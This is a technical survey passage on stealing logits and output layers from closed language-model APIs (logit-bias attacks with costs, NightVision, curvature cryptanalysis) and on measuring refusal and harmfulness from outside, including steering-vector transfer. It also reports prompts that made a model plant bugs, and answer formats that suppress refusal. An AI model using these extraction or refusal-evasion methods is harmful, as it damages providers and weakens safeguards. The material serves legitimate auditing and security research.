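At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of as many as 300 tokens. The bias made the other tokens visible. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five, next to the token R that was likeliest before. The constant that both log-probabilities share cancels, which gives the difference between the original logits:

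logit(R) − logit(i) = log P(R) − log P(i) + B

Each query could reveal four new logits in this way. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
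| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. It also let them compare the matrices extracted from ada and babbage with the real weights, after which they deleted the data. Researchers can rarely check their answers on closed models, so this result is unusually solid.

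Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 rather than about 4,600, because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would account for the excess. The guess is plausible, since corrupted outputs do inflate the count, but it is weak because many models have widths that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 at 1,536 and LLaMA models at 5,120 and 6,656.

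Their more useful finding is that once an outsider has mapped the d-dimensional subspace, the logits of about d tokens determine all the others. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the API calls needed for one complete set of probabilities from at least 20,000 to about 800. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compressed log-probabilities without losing information and used them to reconstruct hidden prompts, with some progress on system messages. Recovering a system message could help explain a refusal, since Llama-2's default system prompt restored much of the refusal that Arditi and colleagues had removed by editing the model's weights.

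The subspace also acts as a signature that can identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues used it to tell apart successive training checkpoints of one small model. If a provider's logits change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An auditor who noticed a sudden change in refusals could check the subspace to narrow down the cause.

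OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI, for instance, stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned.

### Recovery from more restricted interfaces

Even if log-probabilities are hidden, an outsider can recover the logits if users can still set a logit bias. They can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the top logit. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision with an average of 3.7 queries.

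In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) extracted even more from such an interface. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic nobody can detect the addition. However, computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the usual 32-bit format the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32. The logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) imply identical probabilities, but adding a suitable bias makes them round differently, so the model picks a different token. Chen and Gong used this effect to reconstruct the complete output matrix of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, from its choice of tokens alone. They too recovered it only up to an invertible G. The newly exposed quantity, a number common to all the logits, has little bearing on refusal because it never affects what the model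 writes when no bias is applied.

#### What the top K log-probabilities leave open

Without logit bias, an interface that returns only the top K values hides the values for all other tokens. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the full distribution can vary given the returned values. They measured the distance between distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

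Suppose first that the API returns raw logits for the top K tokens. Let τ be the lowest of them and Z the sum of their exponentials. Every hidden logit could be anything up to τ, so the largest possible distance between two distributions that fit the observation is

U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

For a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics problems, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20 and was still 0.809 at K = 100. Each hidden token is unlikely by itself, but there are about 150,000 of them, so together they could hold most of the probability.

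These figures overstate the safety of top-K interfaces. Commercial APIs generally return log-probabilities, from which an outsider can calculate the exact total probability of the visible tokens. The uncertainty is then at most the remaining probability, which averaged only 0.176 at K = 20. However, when the question is harmless, a refusal's opening word will usually be among the hidden tokens, and the outsider learns only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's. Knowing the subspace doesn't help much either, because 20 values are far too few to determine an activation with thousands of dimensions.

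Nie and colleagues also trained student models on what each kind of interface returned for mathematics problems. Students trained on top-K logits gained 12% of the target's advantage over its base model, which came from special training. Students trained on full logits gained 56%, even though they had closed 99% of the measured KL gap to the target, and students trained on worked solutions written by the target gained 96%. Restricting log-probabilities therefore protects a model's exact output distribution much better than it protects the model's skills.

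#### One log-probability at a time

The limits that Nie and colleagues calculated apply to a single observation of each prompt. An attacker who repeats a prompt may see a different token each time, with its own log-probability. Ellis and colleagues built an attack called NightVision that exploits this. It needs only the log-probability of the token the model has just produced, without logit bias or the top-K list.

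NightVision uses prompts for which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so that repeated sampling covers many of them. The researchers used 20,000 such prompts and drew up to a million samples from each. They kept a set of prompts and tokens in which every token had appeared under every prompt, and looked for the model's width in the spectrum of the resulting matrix. Because this spectrum declines gradually, they had to estimate where the signal gives way to noise.

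Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12, but off by 49% to 64% in the worst cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest budget did not produce enough distinct tokens to expose the full width. For a width of 4,096, a 23% error gives an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040, which is close enough to guess a model's general size but not to reconstruct its output layer.

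The budgets ranged from about 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of 4 × 10¹¹. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. Ellis and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters to within about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters.

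NightVision estimates only the model's width. In principle, its matrix also contains the rows of WG for the tokens in the common set, but the data are too noisy to show even the width clearly, so they would probably give a poor estimate of those rows. The study suggests that today's narrower interfaces still leak a model's dimensions, but at a price that makes recovering its output matrix impractical.

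### Learning the output distribution itself

Instead of recovering the weights, an outsider might try to learn how the model would respond to any text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a low-rank structure that could make this feasible. They arranged a model's logits in a larger matrix, with a row for each opening text and a column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of this matrix when the continuation is empty. Nothing in the architecture obviously limits it otherwise, yet a low-rank matrix approximates the full matrix well in a wide range of modern models. The researchers could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

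In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the same team proved that an algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm chooses texts, receives the logits of every possible next token, and produces a new model whose distribution over texts is close to the original's. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

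The theorem relies on two assumptions that current closed models don't meet. The first is access to complete logits, which no interface described above returns directly. The second is that the approximation error falls as a high power of the rank. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the team found that the error falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as large. When a simplified version of the algorithm learned from an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, it produced mostly readable sentences at rank 4,000, though one described a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

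Even under perfect conditions, a copy that is close to the original model in total variation may reproduce improbable refusals poorly, as may one with a small KL divergence. The copy also has its own internal structure, in which a hidden state changes by a linear map after each token, so a refusal direction in the original's middle layers may have no counterpart in the copy.

### How far extraction reaches below the last layer

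Khilar examined what can be learned about the layer beneath the final activations once those activations are recovered. In a toy network of width 64, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the first matrix of an MLP without changing any output. He could also add neurons in pairs that cancelled each other. Many of the weights therefore can't be identified from outputs, but we can infer little about real models from the proportion, because Khilar gave the network inputs that varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. By construction, 56/64 of those weights had no input to act on.

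Outsiders can recover the inner layers of some simpler networks. Many older networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their outputs change linearly with the input, except at kinks where a neuron switches on or off. Researchers can work out a neuron's weights by finding its kinks and measuring how the slope changes there. They have recovered fairly deep ReLU networks this way, but language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks.

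Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, replaced kinks with curvature. In a two-layer MLP, neuron j multiplies the input x by a weight vector w(j), adds a number b(j), and applies a smooth function φ. The matrix of second derivatives of any output r is then

Σ over j of c(r, j) φ″(w(j) · x + b(j)) w(j)w(j)ᵀ

where c(r, j) is the weight from neuron j to output r. Every output mixes the same matrices w(j)w(j)ᵀ in different proportions. Comparing several outputs makes it possible to separate the ingredients, and each one gives the direction of a neuron's weight vector, though not its sign or the neuron's place in the order.

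Hasan and Vassilev tried this on small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the second derivatives from 8,193 queries that moved the input slightly in different directions. The average cosine between the recovered and true directions was 0.919 for networks with GELU activations and 0.940 for those with SiLU, both of which are smooth functions. After they fitted the remaining weights and put the copied MLP into the classifier, the modified classifier agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

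Each query fed a vector directly into one MLP and returned its raw output. Anyone with this access to a language model could already read activations at that layer, so they would not need to extract the weights to find a refusal direction.

#### Why the method fails through a text interface

The user of a language model can only choose tokens, and replacing one token with another moves the input by a fixed and usually large amount. The user therefore can't make the tiny changes needed to measure curvature. The input also passes through every earlier layer before it reaches the MLP of interest, and the MLP's output passes through every later layer before the user sees its effect.

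Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies quantities from different token positions, as do many layers in succession. The curvature of the whole network is therefore no longer a simple mixture of one MLP's weight vectors. APIs also round their outputs, and estimates of second derivatives amplify the rounding errors. Hasan and Vassilev largely solved that problem by adjusting the step size, but a text interface doesn't let the user do this.

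The problem gets harder as models get wider. The method needs 2d² + 1 queries for each point it examines, or about 34 million for a width d of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend extraction past the last layer. Deeper extraction may still be possible, but the published methods would need new ideas, not just more queries.

### What the last layer offers for refusal

With WG and the logits of about d tokens, an outsider can calculate G⁻¹z, the model's final activation in distorted coordinates, for any prompt. With enough harmful and harmless prompts, the outsider could estimate a direction in those coordinates. But the distortion matters. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harmful and harmless means were (6, 4) and (3, 0), and the probe's cut-off was 4.3. A request with activation (8, 0) projects to 4.8, so it falls on the harmful side.

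Applying the G used above moves the means to (2, 4) and (3, 0), so their difference becomes (−1, 4). The request stays at (8, 0). Its dot product with the new difference is −8, below the midpoint of 5.5, so the request is now classified as harmless. A mean difference computed in recovered coordinates can therefore give wrong readings unless the outsider has also fitted the ellipsoid. A linear classifier trained on the labels can avoid this problem because its weights are learned. In this example, the weights (0.6, 1.4) reproduce the original reading of 4.8.

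Such a classifier could be trained on the logits themselves, without the output matrix, because logits are linear functions of the final activation. Extracting the matrix mainly reduces the number of tokens that the outsider must query. There is some evidence that logits contain enough information for this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes on a few dozen of the top final-layer logits recovered many attributes of a model's input, including background details. It also notes that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20. These results may not carry over to refusal, which is a different kind of target from the contents of an input.

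The larger problem is depth. Researchers usually find refusal directions in the middle of the network, where many later layers can still act on them, whereas the last layer turns an activation into a choice of token. An outsider who knows W can tell which final activations favour "Sorry" over "Sure", but not why the model produced them. Adding a vector δ to the final activation adds Wδ to the logits, so steering there is equivalent to setting a logit bias.

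Token position also makes harmfulness harder to read, because the direction that Zhao and colleagues found lies at the end of the user's instruction. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for prompt tokens, but according to Carlini and colleagues, by 2024 it returned them only for tokens the model generated. An outsider could therefore reconstruct final activations no earlier than the last template marker, just before the reply. To look for harmfulness, the outsider would have to rely on whatever signal reaches that position or reappears during the reply, as it did in two of the kinds of jailbreak that Chua and colleagues examined.

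## Reading refusal and harmfulness from answers and token probabilities

An outsider who can't recover a direction's coordinates may still be able to measure something along it. The easiest measurement uses two log-probabilities from the first token of a reply. It doesn't require the output matrix, so the unknown matrix G from the last section doesn't affect it.

### What two log-probabilities measure

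The measurement rests on the identity from the first section, in which z is the final activation and w(a) is token a's row of the output matrix:

log P(a) − log P(b) = z · (w(a) − w(b))

The equation holds because softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two tokens.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", with vectors (1, 2), (2, −1) and (0, 1). A prompt with final activation (2, 1) has logits 4, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The log-probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" are −0.35 and −1.35, which differ by 1. Someone with the weights would get the same number from the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 2) − (2, −1) = (−1, 3), which is −2 + 3 = 1.

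A second prompt, with activation (5, 2), also scores −5 + 6 = 1. The two activations differ by (3, 1), which is perpendicular to (−1, 3), the direction defined by "Sorry" and "Sure". Comparing the two words gives an exact measurement along (−1, 3), but if harmfulness varied along (3, 1) in this model, the comparison would never reveal it.

The same identity applies to changes in a prompt. If deleting a sentence moves the activation from z to z′, the log-odds fall by (z − z′) · (w(a) − w(b)). Chlenski and colleagues caution that the model rescales its activation before applying the output matrix. An edit can therefore shift the log-odds just by changing the activation's length, even if the vector it adds is perpendicular to the direction of interest.

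### How well the first word marks a refusal

Refusals can open in several ways, so the refusal score from the first section uses the total probability P of typical first words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues define it as log(P/(1 − P)). This score covers more kinds of refusal, but it is no longer a projection onto a single vector. With "Sorry" as the only refusing word, the two prompts in the example score 0.87 and 1.00 instead of 1 and 1, because "The" takes a larger share of the first distribution.

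The first word of a reply can be a very good marker of refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two open models about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. In Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies. However, Qwen refused only 375 times in over 29,000 replies, so about 40% of its replies with those openings were not refusals. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which favours "I" as a marker.

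This kind of score did less well against more careful labels. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of the opening "I can't" and compared the scores with labels from a language model and human reviewers for 11,000 replies. About 88% of refusals began with those words. The AUROC was 0.764, so a random refused prompt outscored a random answered one about 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. The score is useful for comparing large groups of prompts but too noisy to predict refusal of a single prompt.

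#### The format of the question matters

Epifantsev and colleagues found that asking for a single letter largely removes the refusals to be measured, although it makes the possible answers known in advance. They took questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open-ended runs and restored the multiple-choice options. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut the probability of a refusing first word from about 0.5 to 0.05.

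The format also changed the model's internal activations. At layer 11, the activations for these questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open-ended format but less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice format, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Disabling ten attention components that promote the answer letters raised the probability of a refusing first word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, which suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in cosine was much weaker and disabling such components did not restore refusal, so the explanation may be specific to Llama. An outsider who relies on log-odds between answer letters, however precise, can therefore miss a refusal that an open-ended question would have produced.

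### Estimating refusal by sampling

Where an interface returns only text, an outsider can send the same prompt n times and count the refusals. If the true refusal probability is p, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

so halving the error takes four times as many replies. The formula breaks down when every reply or no reply is a refusal, since it then gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, handles those cases better. The table gives its 95% range for the true refusal rate.

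| Replies | Half are refusals | None are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 0% to 28% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 0% to 0.4% |

Ten replies can therefore show whether a model nearly always refuses, but not much more. The right-hand column shows a more serious problem for reading a direction. A model that refuses a request once in a thousand tries and one that refuses once in a billion will usually both give no refusals in 100 replies, although their log-odds of refusal differ by almost 14.

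*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's replies to the same harmful prompt vary. The study gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), so each model gave 20 replies per prompt. A judge model labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the most common label among all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and the majority label of ten replies matched it 97.8% of the time. These two rates are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 replies.

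Sampling more replies does not correct a judge's bias. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1%. By the published counts, one judge labeled 87% of the replies as refusals and the other labeled 80%, a gap far larger than the sampling error. On one model's replies, the second judge gave mixed labels to word-for-word identical replies for 9 of 154 prompts. Comparisons of refusal rates between models should at least use the same judge for each model.

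### The information in unlikely words

Log-probabilities avoid the sampling problem because they can reveal a chance of refusal even when the model almost never refuses. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on Llama 2, using 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. With false positives limited to 1%, scoring each prompt by its refusal rate over 100 replies caught none of the toxic prompts, probably because the model refused some harmless prompts every time, and no toxic prompt could score higher. Scoring prompts by the logit of "I" as the first token caught 31% under the same limit.

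The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the model's scores for every vocabulary token as the first token of its answer. On the larger ToxicChat dataset, the classifier detected 42.5% of toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.3% for the original Llama Guard. It could detect toxic prompts even when the model was likely to comply, because these prompts made refusal more likely, though still improbable.

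One of their checks shows that the information lies largely in very unlikely tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, a classifier trained on log-probabilities caught 81.2% of toxic prompts, while one trained on ordinary probabilities caught 1.1%. The probabilities of a one-in-a-million token and a one-in-a-billion token are both close to zero, but their logarithms are far apart. A top-20 interface hides most of these tokens, so the result for the whole vocabulary is weak evidence of what a customer could achieve.

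It is also unclear how much of the score reflects refusal. Hu and colleagues found that classifiers worked better on models with stronger safety training, which supports their interpretation. But the same method applied to GPT-2, which predates such training, caught 40.9% of toxic prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, so part of the signal probably comes from the prompt's subject matter. A classifier trained on human labels will use any clue that predicts them, so its success doesn't prove that it has found the model's own harmfulness direction.

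### Asking the model follow-up questions

An outsider can also study an answer by asking the model follow-up questions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) introduces a method for this called QueRE. After the model answers a prompt, QueRE asks it about 50 questions such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and records the probability of "yes" relative to "no" for each. A linear classifier then learns to predict some property of the original answer from these numbers.

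Each follow-up question makes a new prompt with its own final activation. By the log-odds identity, the model's answer measures that activation along the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no". The 50 numbers in the list therefore measure 50 different activations along one direction, and are not 50 coordinates of the activation behind the original answer.

For GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics problems, QueRE predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.73, while the best competing method scored 0.55. On several open models, it also beat classifiers trained on internal activations. QueRE also detected hidden system prompts that instructed GPT-4o-mini to answer questions wrongly (93% accuracy) or to plant bugs in code (100% accuracy). The question-answering test used only three harmful and three helpful system prompts, so the 93% accuracy may not hold for very different instructions.

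QueRE can work without log-probabilities. In a test on GPT-3.5, replacing the exact probabilities with averages over sampled answers lowered AUROC by less than two points. But sampling requires many calls. With 100 samples per question, 50 questions require 5,000 one-word answers for every prompt.

Sam and colleagues tested correctness, tampering and model identity, but not refusal or harmfulness. Questions about harm could easily be added to their list, but getting the labels would be harder. A classifier can learn to predict whether a closed model will refuse, because anyone can observe its refusals. To learn to predict whether the model represents a request as harmful, the classifier would need examples where this is already known.

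### How much the top logits contain

*What do your logits know?*, a study by researchers at Apple, measured how much information about an input survives at different stages of a model. It used three open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. The researchers showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. Some images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes, and others were photographs. They also blurred images or added noise to change the models' answers.

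They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the image from three sources: the hidden states (the activations at each layer), the output of a tuned lens, and the final logits for the first word of the reply. A tuned lens uses a learned linear map plus a constant to turn each layer's activation into an estimate of the final logits. The estimates for "yes" and "no" across the layers form a trajectory with two numbers per layer.

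To simulate a commercial API, the researchers kept only the 20 highest logits for each reply and set the rest to the lowest of those 20 values. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three models. Colour, shape and size refer to the object in the question, and the last column covers photographs where the question was about something other than a person.

| Source | Colour | Shape | Size | Person present |
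|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 78–85% | 100% | 83–89% | 93–94% |
| Yes/no trajectory | 62–68% | 93–100% | 73–81% | 69–75% |
| Two final logits, yes and no | 14% | 34–37% | 55–56% | 50% |
| Two final logits per layer of the model (66–82) | 75–85% | 96–98% | 72–81% | 73–84% |
| Simulated top-20 interface | 36–56% | 62–73% | 66–71% | 58–62% |

A few dozen final logits were thus about as informative as the trajectory through the whole network, which normally can't be observed without the weights. Probes using the simulated interface recovered much less information, but they did better than chance with as few as 100 training queries and improved little beyond around 5,000.

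Some of the recovered information was already in the question, which always named the object's shape and often its colour. Probes were more accurate for attributes that the question mentioned. The presence of a person is a cleaner test of leakage, and on that test the simulated interface did only 8 to 12 percentage points better than random guessing.

These attributes were all properties of images, and the study did not test harmfulness or refusal, but its results offer an analogy. The kind of noise in an image affected the models' answers and could be identified through the simulated top-20 interface with 81% to 88% accuracy, where chance was 33%. A person in the background was largely irrelevant to the answer and left a much weaker trace. A coming refusal resembles the noise because it changes the reply. When a model complies with a harmful request, the request's harmfulness may be more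 like the person in the background.

### When a model complies with a request it represents as harmful

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last template marker cluster by whether the model is about to accept or refuse the request. Harmful requests that the model accepts fall in the same cluster as harmless ones that it accepts. The model also computes the first word of its reply from this position. A low refusal score there could mean that the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, or that it does and will comply anyway. A high score doesn't establish that the model represents the request as harmful either, since the models sometimes refused requests that they represented as harmless.

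The difference matters to an auditor because in the first case the model has failed to recognise a danger, and in the second it has recognised the danger but its behaviour hasn't changed. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on Qwen2's internal harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. An outsider who watches only for refusals would miss that signal.

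Asking the model directly whether a request could cause harm is a better approach, and the log-odds between the two permitted answers give a graded measure. Forcing a one-word answer hides refusals, but it may make a judgement of harm easier to read. In a discussion of their work, Zhao and colleagues said that without an explicit choice between "No" and "Certainly", a steered model might ignore the question and decline to answer.

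But the answer is still behaviour, so the jailbreak that precedes the question could influence it, as could training on how to discuss safety. Researchers can compare the answers with the harmfulness direction in an open model, but they have to assume that the relationship carries over to a closed one.

### Refusals that do not come from the model

A commercial API may also run separate classifiers on the user's request or the model's reply. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check both requests and replies for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and says that they sometimes block legitimate requests. An outsider who counts these blocks as refusals is measuring the classifier, which has its own weights and directions.

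Counting content-filter blocks as refusals can greatly inflate a model's refusal rate. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, made 600 attempts to test Claude Fable 5.1, and a content filter blocked 585 of them. The refusal rate would be 97.5% if every block counted as a refusal. On the 14 attempts that got through and produced an answer, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Those 14 aren't a random sample, so they don't prove that the model would have answered the rest, but they rule out a general inability or unwillingness to do the task.

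Some interfaces label filter blocks clearly enough to distinguish them from the model's own refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on biosecurity tasks and found that all four companies used such filters. It identified blocks by signs specific to each provider, such as a fixed error message. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that for Claude 4 and later models, the API returns the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes. This name could confuse researchers, because a reply in which the model itself declines is a different event. The guide also describes how to retry a blocked request on a fallback model, so a study that uses this option must record which model produced each answer.

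Labels help only if the provider supplies them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many refusals come from a separate guard model. The researchers could establish what their own guards had received because they ran the software themselves, but they do not claim the same for a third party's guard that users cannot inspect. If a provider replaced a blocked reply with an ordinary-looking apology, the text alone might not reveal the substitution.

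Even a labelled block leaves a gap in the data. *BioDisclose* (2026) gives blocked biomedical requests its safest score, which makes sense for rating the whole product, and repeats the analysis without them. Neither choice suits a study of the model itself. Counting blocks as refusals attributes the filter's decisions to the model, while leaving them out removes many of the requests most likely to be harmful. A mean difference or classifier based on the remaining prompts would describe the model's response to milder requests and might not apply to the ones an auditor cares about most.

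## Translating directions between models when activations can be read

Gupta and colleagues found that independently developed models can arrange texts in similar patterns while using almost unrelated coordinates. A researcher who can read both models' activations can estimate a map between the two coordinate systems and use it to translate a refusal or harmfulness direction from an open model into the target. No interface described so far returns these activations. The experiments are still relevant to closed models because they test how much two models have in common when the map between them can be estimated.

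### Fitting the map

Researchers run the same sentences, usually from neutral text such as encyclopedia passages, through both models. For each sentence they record an activation x from the source model A, where they already know the direction, and an activation y from the target model B. They then fit a matrix M and an offset b so that y ≈ Mx + b. The fit uses no labels for harmfulness or refusal, so M translates a direction correctly only if the two models' encodings of the concept already correspond on neutral text.

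Ridge regression chooses the M and b that minimise

Σ ‖y − Mx − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over the sentences, and ‖M‖² is the sum of M's squared entries. The penalty α keeps the entries small, which matters when there are more entries than data. With two models of width 4,096, 600 sentences give about 2.5 million equations for nearly 17 million entries. If the columns of X and Y hold the activations after subtracting each model's average, the solution is

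M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

The other common method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖Y − QX‖² over matrices with QᵀQ = I. If the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is USVᵀ, the best choice is

Q = UVᵀ

Dropping S removes the stretching, so Q preserves lengths and angles. If the models differ in width or there are few sentences, Q preserves them only within a subspace. A map fitted to 600 centred sentences covers at most 599 dimensions and loses any part of a direction outside them.

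### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

A steering vector δ is a displacement. When A's activation moves from x to x + δ, the corresponding activation in B moves from Mx + b to M(x + δ) + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the corresponding steering vector in B is Mδ.

A probe with weights w gives an activation the score w · x. To compute the same score from B's activation, the researcher has to get back to A first. Suppose the reverse map is x ≈ Ny + c. Then

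w · x ≈ w · (Ny + c) = (Nᵀw) · y + w · c

so the probe's weights in B are Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The last term raises every score by the same amount and doesn't affect their order. Researchers fit N separately, with the two models exchanged, because M has no exact inverse when the widths differ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call the two rules the steering law and the probe law.

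The two-coordinate example shows why steering vectors and probes need different maps. Let A have the steering vector (3, 4) and the probe (0.6, 0.8), and let B be identical except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The forward map doubles the first coordinate, so the steering vector becomes (6, 4). The reverse map halves it, so the probe becomes (0.3, 0.8). Two requests with activations (2, 6) and (8, 0) in A score 6.0 and 4.8. Their activations in B are (4, 6) and (16, 0), and the translated probe gives the same scores. Translating the probe with the forward map instead would give weights of (1.2, 0.8) and scores of 9.6 and 19.2, which reverses the order of the two requests.

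The product of the probe and the steering vector is 5 in both models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that only such products stay the same when a network's internal coordinates change. For a pure rotation, the laws for translating probes and steering vectors are the same, because the transpose of a rotation's inverse is the rotation itself. The quarter turn from the earlier example sends (3, 4) to (4, −3) under either law.

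### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker tested both laws on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three models from different families. They read and steered each model at one layer, a little before its midpoint, and fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts. The main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, which gave 12 comparisons across the six ordered pairs of models.

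They first compared probing and steering inside each model. Writing Δ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance of activations within a class, they built a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

A very large λ gives the mean difference. A smaller λ gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class vary a lot, which usually makes a better classifier. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a fairly small λ and the best steering vector lay closer to the mean difference. The comparison held constant how much each vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference barely separated the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment,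 but it still steered the model.

An auditor who wants to read a concept and an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour may therefore need different vectors, even within one model. The results across models are consistent with this. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.97, a translated one would score between about 0.88 and 0.93. Translated mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, a lower percentage than the translated probe kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

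The choice of law made a large difference when Gemma was involved. Probes translated into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC under the probe law, but between −10% and 17% under the steering law. Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the native steering effect in the other two models under the steering law, but almost no effect under the probe law. Researchers who used one law for both probing and steering could wrongly conclude that two models do not share a concept.

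#### How firm the difference is

Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for calling a concept shared, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by those thresholds. In most of those nine, the steering ratio fell between weak sharing (below 50%) and strong sharing (80% or more). Of the other three, one showed strong sharing for the probe but weak sharing for steering, and two showed strong sharing for both.

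The probe figures also overstate how well the probes translate, because AUROC can't exceed 1. When the target's own probe scores 0.96 to 0.98, a translated probe can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of the above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, the translated probes kept 65% to 79%, and they kept a larger share than steering did in nine of the 12 comparisons instead of 11. The maps may account for some of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Since each model took part in most of the comparisons, 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

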